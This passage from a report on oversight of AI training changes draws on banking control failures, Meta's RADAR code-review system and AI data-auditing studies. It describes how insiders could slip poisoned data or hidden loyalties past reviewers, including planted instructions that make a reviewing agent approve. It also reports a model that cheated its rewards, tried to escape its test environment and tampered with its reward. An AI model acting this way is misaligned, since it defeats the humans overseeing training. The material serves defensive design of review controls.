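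Citigroup did not confirm the amount, but said that a payment of this size could not have gone out and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank. No money did leave, so this is a reasonable defence of the system as a whole. But an official who knows about the other controls has less reason to read each amount carefully.

### Three approvals for one Revlon payment

In August 2020 Citibank, Citigroup's main banking subsidiary, was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. The bank meant to pass on $7.8 million in interest to the lenders but sent them about $900 million.

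According to the trial judge's 2021 account, the staff had to enter the interest payment in the bank's software as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. Directing the principal there required entries in three fields, but the contractor who prepared the payment filled in only one. A second contractor checked his work and passed it to a Citibank manager, who gave the final approval and wrote that the principal was going to the internal account. All three people believed that one field was enough.

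The manager asked the right question, which was where the principal would go. He got the wrong answer because he misunderstood the software in the same way as the two people before him, so the third approval added almost nothing.

Staff discovered the error the next day, after the money had gone. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million, and the trial judge ruled that they could. An appeals court ruled in favor of Citibank in September 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *2nd circ gives citi win in 500m revlon wire transfer fight* (2022). The bank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's running record of the case, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

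### The 711 warnings

Citigroup's trading error of 2 May 2022 involved a different kind of approval. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated it, and neither describes a second person who had to release the order. The trader had to get past a series of automatic warnings, and two teams were supposed to watch what happened next. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) give the sequence almost minute by minute:

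- 08:48: The team that monitored the bank's own orders was on scheduled leave, so it handed over to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders.
- 08:54: The trader, who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value. This created an order for $444 billion.
- The trader checked the size in one place on the screen. A data feed had failed, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader saw the expected number and continued.
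- 08:56: A box opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Among them were 65 hard blocks, which the trader could not override and which stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader overrode all the other warnings with one click.
- A second box gave the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".
- 09:07: The trader opened a risk screen to make sure that a junior colleague had booked a related trade, and saw a large and growing position that should not have existed.
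- 09:10: After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order.

By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The most important warning, about the order's total value, was at the bottom of the list. Because the data feed had failed, it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("Wave notional" means the total value). Someone who scrolled through all 711 lines would still not have learned the total, though the hundreds of warnings above that message should have made them stop.

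The monitoring also failed. The desk covering for the absent team received 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million, and escalated none of them. Its staff noticed the market falling, then called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

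Both regulators single out the London desk's lack of a hard limit on an order's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the bank gave the London desk a $4 billion limit eleven days after the error. The erroneous order was 111 times that size. Such a limit works even when the trader is tired or hurried, whereas a warning he can dismiss depends on his attention. A hard limit would also block a huge order entered on purpose.

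Automatic limits can also weaken over time. One of the bank's controls suspended trading in a share whose price had moved by 5%. Staff raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error more than two years later. An AI company that suspends a check for one urgent release could easily forget to restore it.

### Robo-signing

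In the mortgage scandal of 2010, employers had organised sign-off so that nobody could do it properly. In many American states, a lender must go to court to take back a home and file a sworn statement by someone who has checked the borrower's records. Employees of large mortgage companies had been signing thousands of these statements without checking anything, a practice that became known as robo-signing. One employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which left him about a minute for each if he worked 21 eight-hour days and did nothing else.

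The statements also carried a second signature, from a notary, who is supposed to watch the person sign and confirm who he is. Notaries stamped many of the statements without having been in the room, yet the court files looked complete. The practice came to light largely because homeowners' lawyers questioned the signers under oath about what they did before signing. Several lenders halted foreclosures that autumn, and in 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement that covered this and other abuses.

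Fatigue is a poor description of this, because even a well-rested, conscientious person could not have checked 10,000 files a month. The companies that set the workload could have calculated the time available per file. The same holds for an AI company that gives its approvers 45 seconds per request.

### Relying on the other check

Each signer had a plausible reason to look less hard, though none of these accounts records what the signers were thinking. The person who enters a payment knows that a colleague will check it. The colleague knows that someone closer to the transaction has already prepared it, and both know that further controls come later. Each may rely on another check to catch any errors. The cancer nurses who found a second check reassuring described something similar.

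In January 2021, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup's trading business asked the technology team to switch off some checks in one system because another system had already made them. Because of a bug, the change also switched off checks that the bank still needed. Nobody noticed until May, when a stock exchange saw Citigroup sending it about 600 orders a second for the same share. The bank generated more than a million orders before its staff stopped them. Its monitoring teams had seen nothing because the control that would have alerted them was among those switched off.

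Responsibility was also unclear on the morning of the 2022 error. According to the FCA, there was a "general understanding" that the desk for clients' orders would take over when the usual team was away. But that desk did not ordinarily watch for suspended orders from the bank's own traders, and the team that spotted part of the problem treated it as something to report to that desk. Two teams were responsible for monitoring the order, but the trader found the mistake.

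Naming one responsible reviewer would remove some of this confusion, but it would not give her a reason to spend longer on each request. Her incentives are easiest to see with some invented numbers. Suppose one training change in 10,000 is bad, a bad one costs the company $50 million, and 20 more minutes of reading would raise an approver's chance of catching it from 20% to 60%. On average, those 20 minutes are worth

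1/10,000 × 0.4 × $50 million = $2,000

to the company, far more than they cost in salary. Now suppose that the company traces only one miss in 20 back to the approver, and that being blamed would cost her $100,000 in lost pay and prospects. To her, the same 20 minutes are worth

1/10,000 × 0.4 × 1/20 × $100,000 = $0.20.

She has to weigh those 20 cents against an impatient colleague and 20 minutes of her own work. Even if the company traced every miss, the figure would rise only to $4, so stricter blame is a weak remedy when faults are this rare. The company would do better to count review as part of her job and not penalise her for the delay.

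When faults are common and easy to trace, incentives change how carefully people check. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) reports an experiment with loan officers at commercial banks. When pay depended on how many loans officers made, they approved more loans, and the average quality was lower. Officers who were rewarded for good loans and penalized for bad ones examined applications more carefully and were more likely to detect the bad ones, while lending only slightly less. However, a bad loan becomes apparent when the borrower stops paying, whereas reviewers may never learn that a dataset was bad.

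An approver also has a reason to keep quiet if she later suspects that she missed something. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied the internal reports of a commercial bank that routinely rotated loan officers among borrowers. Officers tended not to report bad news that reflected poorly on their own ability. When they expected to be replaced soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, because admitting a problem hurt their careers less than having a successor expose it. The successor could report bad news in her first six months without harming her own career. An engineer who inherits a dataset that someone else approved can likewise report its problems without harming hers.

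### How loan officers adapt to a second person

In the cases so far, the second signer was inattentive or mistaken. Brown and colleagues studied approvers who did intervene, and found that the two-signature rule had changed what the first signer told them.

Their data cover 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses, proposed by 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks between 2006 and 2013. A rating runs from 1 (most likely to default) to 8 (least likely), and it affects the terms the bank can offer. The loan officer knows the client and proposes the rating in three steps:

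1. Software calculates a score from the client's accounts, age and repayment history.
2. The loan officer answers seven questions about matters such as the quality of the firm's management, mostly by choosing "below average", "average" or "above average". For clients with weak accounts these answers make no difference, but for those with the strongest accounts only the answers can move the rating.
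3. The loan officer may override the result in either direction, but has to file a report giving the reasons.

For about 77% of the ratings, a second person, the credit officer, then reviewed the file and could change the rating. Whether a rating needed this approval depended on the loan officer's rank and on how much the bank stood to lose, so loan officers knew in advance whether a rating would be reviewed. The banks rewarded loan officers, directly or indirectly, for the volume of their lending, but did not reward credit officers for it.

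Brown and colleagues found that loan officers proposed significantly higher ratings when a credit officer had to approve them. Credit officers evidently expected this and corrected the ratings downwards. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that credit officers could least easily observe and were least likely to correct. Overall, they found that requiring the credit officer's approval did not make the process better at using information about clients.

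This failure differs from rubber-stamping because the credit officers did correct ratings, but some of their work removed a bias that the approval rule itself had encouraged. The arrangement is also unfair to honest loan officers. If credit officers routinely lower ratings, a client who was rated accurately ends up with a rating that is too low, and his loan officer learns to inflate the next one.

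Engineers who propose training changes have similar reasons to slant their descriptions. An engineer who wants a dataset in the next model may call it a "minor refresh". Experienced engineers know that approvers check the settings but rarely ask how an agent generated the data. An approver cannot easily mark down a dataset the way a credit officer marks down a rating. She can only accept it, refuse it or ask questions, and refusing or asking questions causes delay.

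Much of the study's raw contrast is between banks that may differ in other ways, because more than 90% of ratings needed approval at three banks, almost none did at two, and only one had a substantial mix. Brown and colleagues also cite Berg (2014), who found that internal risk management did reduce credit risk in mortgage lending, where loan officers have less discretion. A second person may be more useful when the first has fewer soft judgements to make. That would favour having reviewers check a training run's settings over having them judge its author's account of the data.

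### What the rule does achieve

The four-eyes rule still makes fraud harder. A thief who can't release his own payment has to approach a colleague, who may refuse and report him. Some people who would steal alone won't take that risk. The bank also records both names, so when it discovers one false payment, it can check everything else the same two people handled together.

Careless approval weakens some of these benefits more than others. The record remains useful as long as the company keeps the exact version the approver saw. But if the checker releases whatever arrives, a thief no longer needs an accomplice, only a careless colleague, and careless colleagues are usually more common than dishonest ones. An approver who shares a bonus with the author for shipping a model on time may also go along with a dubious change without thinking of it as collusion.

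The cases above do not show that second approvals usually fail. These cases became public because something went badly wrong, and all three payment and trading errors come from one bank that regulators had pursued for years over its controls. The public record leaves out wrong payments that a checker sends back and thefts abandoned because the thief would have needed an accomplice. It also leaves out thefts by two colleagues who are never caught.

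Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before, according to an internal report described in Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). A near miss is a wrong amount that the bank processed and then recovered, so the count leaves out errors that checkers stopped beforehand and can't be used to work out what share they missed. Ten near misses could mean that checkers missed 1% of 1,000 errors or half of 20. The fall from 13 could be due to better checking, fewer errors by staff, or chance.

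## Sending fewer changes to human reviewers

If approvers have only a few minutes for each request, a company can give them more time by sending them fewer requests. To choose which changes to send, it can sort them into risk tiers, which are groups of changes that get the same depth of review because they could do similar harm. The Swiss banks that Brown and colleagues studied used a simple version of this, requiring a second signature for only some ratings.

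### How sorting works

The procedure starts with facts that software can look up:

- who or what produced the change, and how its earlier changes turned out;
- which files, datasets or models it touches;
- how large it is;
- where its output can go next.

Rules then put the change in a class. The first rules pick out the kinds of change that should always go to a person, however harmless they look. A score or a list of conditions sorts the rest, and anything the rules don't recognise should also go to a person. Each class has a fixed treatment, such as an entry in a log, automatic checks, or a full human review.

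In the running example, each of the 300 daily training changes gets ten minutes of review. If only 15 of them need a person, each of those can get 200 minutes. Bad changes also make up a larger share of what people read. If one change in 10,000 is bad and the sorting puts every bad one among the 15, then one in every 500 changes they read is bad. That is 20 times the original rate, though still far below the rate of targets in the visual search experiments.

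OpenAI sorted its work in a similar way in August 2026, after pausing some of it over cyber risks. The company assessed individual workloads before letting them resume and applied the strictest controls to its Astra models and other cyber-related work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

### Meta's RADAR

The best-documented system of this kind, RADAR, reviews ordinary code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how it approves some changes to Meta's code without human review. Meta built it because its reviewers were falling behind. In one year, the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and Meta attributes more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. The changes that people submitted also grew 105.9% longer. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24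 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

A change goes through these stages:

1. **Origin.** RADAR separates changes by people from changes by programs. If a fixed script makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, people vet the script once and its changes skip the risk score and the AI review. Meta's coding agent, RACER, works from standing instructions called runbooks. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents (failures in live services) in the past 60 days, and if people seldom reverted or rejected them.
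2. **Eligibility.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, and code under the financial-reporting controls of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law. Human authors need a suitable role and a place on an on-call rota, and interns need at least 60 days in the job.
3. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. By default, a person's change qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. An agent's change has to be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if its runbook has a good record.
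4. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into safe kinds, such as deleting unused code, or risky kinds, such as a logic error or a security hole. It can approve only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. **Tests and limits.** Automatic tests must be in an acceptable state. Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Approved changes by programs then wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

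A change written by a person can enter the shared code immediately if it passes every stage, with a human review afterwards. If it also meets stricter conditions, it needs no human review. A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer as usual. Parts of Meta can set their own limits, and one has effectively switched off the risk score for changes written by programs and relies on the AI review instead.

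RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them (62%) to the shared code. At its peak it reviewed 25,000 a day. Meta loosened the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues do not give the earlier approval rate, so the effect of loosening the threshold is unclear. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%". A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

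### Why RADAR's incident rate is so low

RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. These differences don't show that RADAR is a better reviewer than Meta's engineers, because it picks the changes least likely to go wrong. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that changes were not assigned to it at random.

Their own example of how the risk score performs shows how much selection alone can affect incident rates. Suppose the score flags the riskiest 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. Out of 100,000 changes, 100 of which cause incidents, it flags 10,000, of which 60 cause incidents. The other 90,000 include the remaining 40. The incident rate is then 0.6% in the flagged group and 0.044% in the rest, a ratio of more than 13 before any review. RADAR's usual thresholds are stricter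 than this, and it also applies the exclusions. The one-fiftieth figure could therefore arise even if the AI reviewer never caught a fault.

A smaller problem is that the denominator of these rates includes changes that RADAR reviewed but did not land. If most of those changes never entered the code by any route, the true rates would be higher, though by a factor of at most 1.6.

Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Their conclusion is better evidence that Meta lost little by dropping human review for these changes, although it is the company's own judgement in hindsight. To learn how RADAR compares with people, Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and count the faults in each half.

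### Tiers for training changes

No AI developer is known to have published a complete scheme like Meta's for training changes. A plausible one would depend mostly on where the output of a change can go:

| Training change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Experiment whose data and weights cannot reach a model in use | Log entry only |
| Repeat of an approved run | Automatic check that data, code and settings are identical |
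| New settings within a range that people have approved | Automatic tests and an AI reviewer, with a person if either objects |
| New or edited data, reward or task environment that will enter a model in use | Full review by a second approver |
| Weights or data from a successful experiment, when someone wants to use them in such a model | Full review by a second approver |
| Change to the filters, the monitoring or the sorting rules | Full review, whatever its score |

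The last row follows Meta's example. RADAR won't automatically land changes from a runbook with "test" in its name, because Meta does not want agents changing the tests without human oversight.

The top row is safe only if experiments have their own storage and the system that builds released models refuses any dataset or checkpoint without a full approval. Otherwise, reviewers have only the author's word that a change "cannot reach a model in use". The log is also of little use if nobody reads it. Anthropic aims by 1 January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

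The full review fits well at the point of entry because more evidence exists by then. An approver at launch can only read the inputs, but one reviewing a finished experiment can also test the resulting model. Authors will also care more about the decision, since a dataset that improved nothing will never come up for approval.

Anthropic has used such a gate. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was producing reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks a model practises on, with their graders) faster than it could vet them. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating, and required each repaired environment to pass a new certification before being used in another run. After a later pause, it let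 most reinforcement learning resume but held back some high-risk environments until people could review them.

Even with 200 minutes, an approver can only sample a large dataset. If 250 of a million rows are bad and she spends ten seconds on each row she reads, she has a 26% chance of seeing at least one bad row, compared with 1.5% in ten minutes.

### How bad changes avoid the full review

Sorting does harm when a bad change lands in a low tier. Suppose that a ten-minute review misses 80% of bad changes, a 200-minute review misses 50%, and the automatic checks miss 90%. If a share *s* of the bad changes goes to the automatic checks, the company misses

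0.9 × *s* + 0.5 × (1 − *s*).

This is less than 80% as long as *s* is below 75%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that even fairly poor sorting can help against mistakes. But if an insider knows the rules well enough to get all his changes into the low tier, *s* is 100% and the company does worse than when everyone had ten minutes.

Rules for deciding which changes need human review should use facts that the person submitting the change does not supply. A malicious insider can label any change a "minor refresh", but would find it hard to fake the system's own record of which files changed. A company can also send reviewers a random sample of automatically approved changes, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding human review.

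An experimental model can also influence a released one without its weights leaving the laboratory, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested one such case in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. A badly behaved model generated only sequences of numbers, and another model picked up the bad behaviour by training on them. Someone reading those numbers would have no reason to object. The full review should therefore cover which model wrote the data, and treat that model's own training as part of the change.

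Many small changes can also add up to a large one. If additions of up to 20 rows skip human review, an insider could insert 250 bad rows with 13 additions in under three weeks. RADAR's daily caps wouldn't prevent this, because they stop one runbook from flooding the system but set no limit on the total over a month. A better rule would track every change to a dataset since its last full review, including who made it, and show the approver the combined difference. Even a single small change can be unsafe. Egler and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten examples, mixed with harmless data, were enough to get a model to answer harmful questions.

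Unintentional faults also accumulate. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments that monitoring or review had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The released models that Anthropic tested in the cybersecurity simulations did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic does not report the effect of training on each environment alone, but a reviewer who saw only one could easily have called its fault minor.

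A deeper weakness of the risk score is that it can miss sabotage. Meta's model was trained on past incidents, almost all of them presumably accidents, so it can recognise the kind of change that tends to break things, but a saboteur will try to make a harmful change look safe. If an earlier act of sabotage went undetected, no incident was recorded, and the model was trained on that change as a safe example. A clean 60-day history is good evidence against carelessness, but a patient insider can build one up.

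### AI agents that audit training data

An AI reviewer can read every row, which no human approver can. Some developers already rely on AI reviewers, mostly to catch tasks that reward cheating. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a model family from Xiaomi, describes an agent that looks for shortcuts in each environment before training, and audits of the model's behaviour during training. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, not counting any the audits missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions across 147 environments. Software searched for warning signs, such as a model reading the grader's files or a large cluster of sessions with exactly the same score. The developers confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

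These audits look for accidental faults. The closest test against a hostile author is by Egler and colleagues, who studied customers rather than insiders. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which a malicious customer can use to remove the model's safeguards. The researchers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to audit these fine-tuning jobs and score the risk of each from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight malicious jobs and five harmless ones. Every row of the malicious datasets looked harmless by itself, so ordinary content filters passed the data.

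| What the agent could use | Malicious jobs caught, at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| A standard test of harmful requests on the finished model | 19.4% |
| The dataset | 23.1% |
| The dataset, and questions to the model before and after training | 20.3% |
| All of the previous row, plus summaries of every row of data, tests adapted to the dataset, and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The agent did best when it formed a suspicion from the data and then tested the finished model for it. Reading the data alone was not enough, which is another reason to put the full review after the experiment. Summaries of the whole dataset let the agent find small amounts of bad data mixed into mostly good data, which it otherwise tended to miss. It did worst on the number sequences.

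The 56.2% detection rate is fragile. Its 1% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, so the true rate could be several times higher. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to run code but left its other tools, detection at the same false-alarm rate fell to 4.2%. They also chose the best of nine sets of tools using the same audits they reported, which tends to overstate the best set's performance. A separate result is more encouraging. With access only to the dataset and the two models, a single audit caught 5.6% of malicious jobs with no false alarms, while an agent that reviewed ten such audits and could investigate further caught 49.4%.

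Newer models would probably do better. But the agent in this study knew to look for answers to dangerous requests, and a model with a hidden loyalty might not give any. An automated check of the data caught the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted, but a similar filter missed Phantom Transfer.

Anthropic has tried a broader check, examining a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a later re-run also found nothing. This may mean the existing reviews work well. However, a sample could easily leave out 250 bad rows. Anthropic's *Previous goals* also describes the aim as finding egregious conflicts "in ways that Claude itself can detect", and Claude may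 not recognise faults that its successor would learn from.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Adding a second AI reviewer helps less than it seems to if both tend to miss the same things. Suppose each misses 20% of bad changes. The share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m),

where m is 20% and r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, both miss 4%. If r is 0.2, they miss 7%, and if r is 0.77, they miss 16%, which is hardly better than one reviewer.

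The 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting differs from review, so the figure is only a rough guide, but studies of other tasks also find that models share errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. If that continues, AI reviewers' errors will overlap more as companies come to depend on them more.

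It is less clear whether buying the second reviewer from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models chose the same wrong answer more often when they shared a developer or base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better, which is closer to a reviewer's job, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a different kind of AI judge went wrong in the same places as language models, and that paying for a better version of either didn't fix this.

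The overlap between author and reviewer could be worst in AI training, where one family of models may write the data, learn from it and review it. Such overlap already occurs in ordinary code review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found 928 review conversations in which an AI agent reviewed an agent's code, and in 872 of them (94%) the agent was reviewing its own work. If a model has already acquired a hidden loyalty, asking it to check its successor's training data gives it another chance to pass that loyalty on. A company could instead use an older version whose training it trusts, or another company's model, though it may not want to show its unreleased data to a competitor.

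### Trusting the automatic reviewer too much or too little

People often accept a computer's verdict without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An approver who sees "AI review: no problems found" above a dataset is primed to agree, like a nurse who is told the dose by a colleague before double-checking it. At a company studied by He and colleagues, people's silent approvals multiplied as AI reviews spread, though it isn't clear from the records whether one caused the other.

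The clearest evidence from an AI developer weighs against sending fewer changes to human reviewers. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Both errors could happen because approving is the easier choice. A clean verdict lets the approver finish, while acting on a warning gives her more work and delays a colleague. This is a guess, but it fits the incentives of the bank clerks and engineers described earlier.

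False alarms make reviewers more likely to dismiss real warnings. Suppose an AI auditor that matches Egler and colleagues' best results screens all 300 changes a day, and one change in 10,000 is sabotage. It would raise about three false alarms a day and catch sabotage about once every 59 working days, by which time reviewers would have investigated nearly 180 false alarms. An approver who dismissed every warning unread would be right more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's reviewers had a much easier task, because over 10% of their environments were faulty, but they still dismissed some real warnings.

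A company can reduce both errors by having the approver write down what she thinks the data would teach a model before she sees the AI's verdict. To dismiss a warning, she would also have to state what she checked.

### Whether people should stop reviewing code

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that software teams should stop requiring human review for most changes. He writes that AI agents can find defects, enforce style and explain the code to colleagues more cheaply than people can. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and the queue grows as agents write more code. A common compromise is to have agents write code and require people to approve it. Monperrus calls this a dead end because people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests.

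The author offers no new data, and some of his support is thin. His main benchmark measures whether agents can repair software, not whether they can spot a fault in somebody else's change. To support the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code, he cites a 2015 article, written before coding agents existed. The author also calls agent reviews deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, but Egler and colleagues' agent gave different scores to the same job in different audits. However, the record from He and colleagues' company supports his point about compromise better than the source he cites.

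Zhong and colleagues conclude the opposite, that human oversight remains critical. They examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Code authors adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. The agents' adopted suggestions tended to increase the code's length and complexity more than people's did.

Their numbers can also support the opposing view. Agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, but authors adopted about 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people. Authors also had to deal with some 73,000 agent suggestions they did not use. Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality, because an author can ignore a correct warning.

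The difference between agents' and people's comments is more relevant to training changes. More than 95% of agents' comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects. When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. An insider can remove every visible defect from a dataset but still needs a plausible explanation of who asked for it.

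Monperrus's remedies are also weaker for training than for code. He proposes guarding against AI reviewers' mistakes by requiring several independent agents to agree, but the agents make some of the same mistakes. He concedes that a malicious author can plant text in a change that instructs the reviewing agent to approve it, and that nobody has fully solved this problem. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their own agent and failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. A dataset consists largely of text, so it has many places to hide such an instruction.

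Both sides would keep human reviewers for some changes, but they disagree about how much counts as high risk. Monperrus would keep people for high-risk changes, new architectures, and regulated code for which somebody must be legally accountable. Meta keeps them for its financial-reporting code. For routine code, Monperrus probably has the better case, since tests catch many faults and a revert takes minutes. New data or weights entering a released model belong with the high-risk changes. No company has published how many bad changes its AI reviewers miss, and people seem less likely than a second AI to repeat the first one's mistakes.

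## Choosing reviewers and giving them time and authority

Sorting changes by risk gives approvers more time for the riskiest ones, but an insider can still wait to submit a bad change until approvers are hurried. Suppose approvers miss 10% of bad changes on ordinary days and 60% in the rush before a deadline, when a tenth of all changes arrive. If honest mistakes are spread evenly across the changes, approvers miss 15% of them (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%), while an insider who submits a bad change during the rush gets it through 60% of the time.

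A measure that reduces accidents may therefore do nothing about insiders:

| | Missed on ordinary days | Missed in the rush | Accidents missed | Insider's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 10% | 60% | 15% | 60% |
| Better reviews on ordinary days | 5% | 60% | 10.5% | 60% |
| Better reviews in the rush | 10% | 30% | 12% | 30% |
| The system picks the moment at random | 10% | 60% | 15% | 15% |

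A company that counted only accidents would choose the arrangement in the second row, which does nothing to stop an insider. The arrangement in the last row requires no extra effort from the approvers and cuts an insider's chance of success to a quarter.

Reviewers also differ in how readily they approve requests, as the Utah police officers knew when they held back a warrant application until a more favourable judge came on duty. So a sensible rule is that the author should not choose the reviewer or the time of review.

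Authors still have to decide when their work is ready, but a company could stop accepting new data and rewards several days before it fixes the contents of a model, and make later submissions wait for the next version. Engineers will then rush to meet the earlier date, but approvers will have the remaining days to review what was submitted. If a version takes 30 working days and submissions close three days before the end, about a tenth of the work misses its intended version. The company should also avoid giving reviews to whoever is available when the usual reviewers are away. Citigroup did something similar with its monitoring on the morning of its 2022 trading error.

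### One named reviewer, picked by the system

Many teams send review requests to a group, so each member can assume that somebody else will respond. Psychologists call this the bystander effect. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested a remedy at Meta. When an author assigned a code change only to a team, software ranked the most likely reviewers and picked one of the top three at random. The trial covered 12,500 authors, half of whom kept the existing process.

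Changes spent 11.6% less time waiting for review or under review when a person was named to review them. To guard against rubber-stamping, the researchers also measured how long reviewers had each change open on their screens, and found no significant difference. Changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than before, although one developer had worried that the extra assignments would take time away from other reviews. This is good evidence that naming a reviewer has few downsides, but the trial didn't count faults, so it doesn't show whether named reviewers catch more of them.

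Choosing reviewers at random also makes it harder for an insider to get a friend or accomplice as his reviewer. If the system picks one reviewer from 25 qualified people, one of whom is his accomplice, he has a 4% chance of getting her, compared with 100% if he can choose the reviewer himself.

People who pick their own reviewers choose familiar ones. When Rigby and colleagues built a model to predict who would review a change, the best predictor was how much time a candidate had recently spent looking at the author's work. It accounted for 34% of the model's predictive power, while having written the changed files accounted for only 5%. Familiarity is useful for ordinary code, because a regular reviewer knows the project. But reviewer-selection software trained on past choices will keep pairing the same people, and if authors have been avoiding strict reviewers, it may learn not to suggest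 them.

The system's choice also has to be binding. In another trial, with 28,000 authors, Meta moved less busy reviewers up the list of five suggestions but let authors pick anyone they liked. In a simulation on past data, this had cut the top-ranked reviewer's workload by 73%. In the trial, the workload fell by only 18%, because authors who thought the first name unsuitable looked further down the list. Authors chose the top name for 20% of changes, down from 30%. Most of those who looked further were presumably trying to find someone who knew the code, but an insider could use the same freedom to find a reviewer who didn't.

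An author should also not be able to get a different reviewer by withdrawing a request and resubmitting it. If a fifth of reviewers are lenient and reviewers are assigned at random, an insider has a 20% chance of getting a lenient one on the first try, 49% within three tries and 67% within five. The same reviewer should therefore keep the change, including any later versions, unless she hands it back and explains why.

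Randomly chosen reviewers tend to know less about the project. Singh and colleagues found that developers accepted more incorrect code when the code was complex, and someone new to a project will find more of its code complex. Drawing only from qualified people, as Meta did, partly addresses this problem. For difficult changes, a company could let the author consult an expert of her choice and have the system choose the approver. That takes two people's time, so it suits the few changes in the highest tier. If only three people in the company understand a particular grader, choosing among them at random adds little, and the company would do better to train a fourth.

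### Moving reviewers around

Rotation moves a person off an area of work after a few months, whereas random assignment mixes authors and reviewers every day. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, suggests that organisations consider rotating the people who give joint approvals to reduce the risk of collusion. This advice is in NIST's catalogue of security controls, and myctrl.tools reproduces it in *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*.

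Rotation can also make people more honest about their own work. Loan officers who expected a successor reported more bad news, as described earlier, and the bank's lending decisions then followed their reports more closely (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010, *Information and incentives inside the firm*). An approver who knows that a colleague will take over her datasets in March has a similar reason to write down her doubts now.

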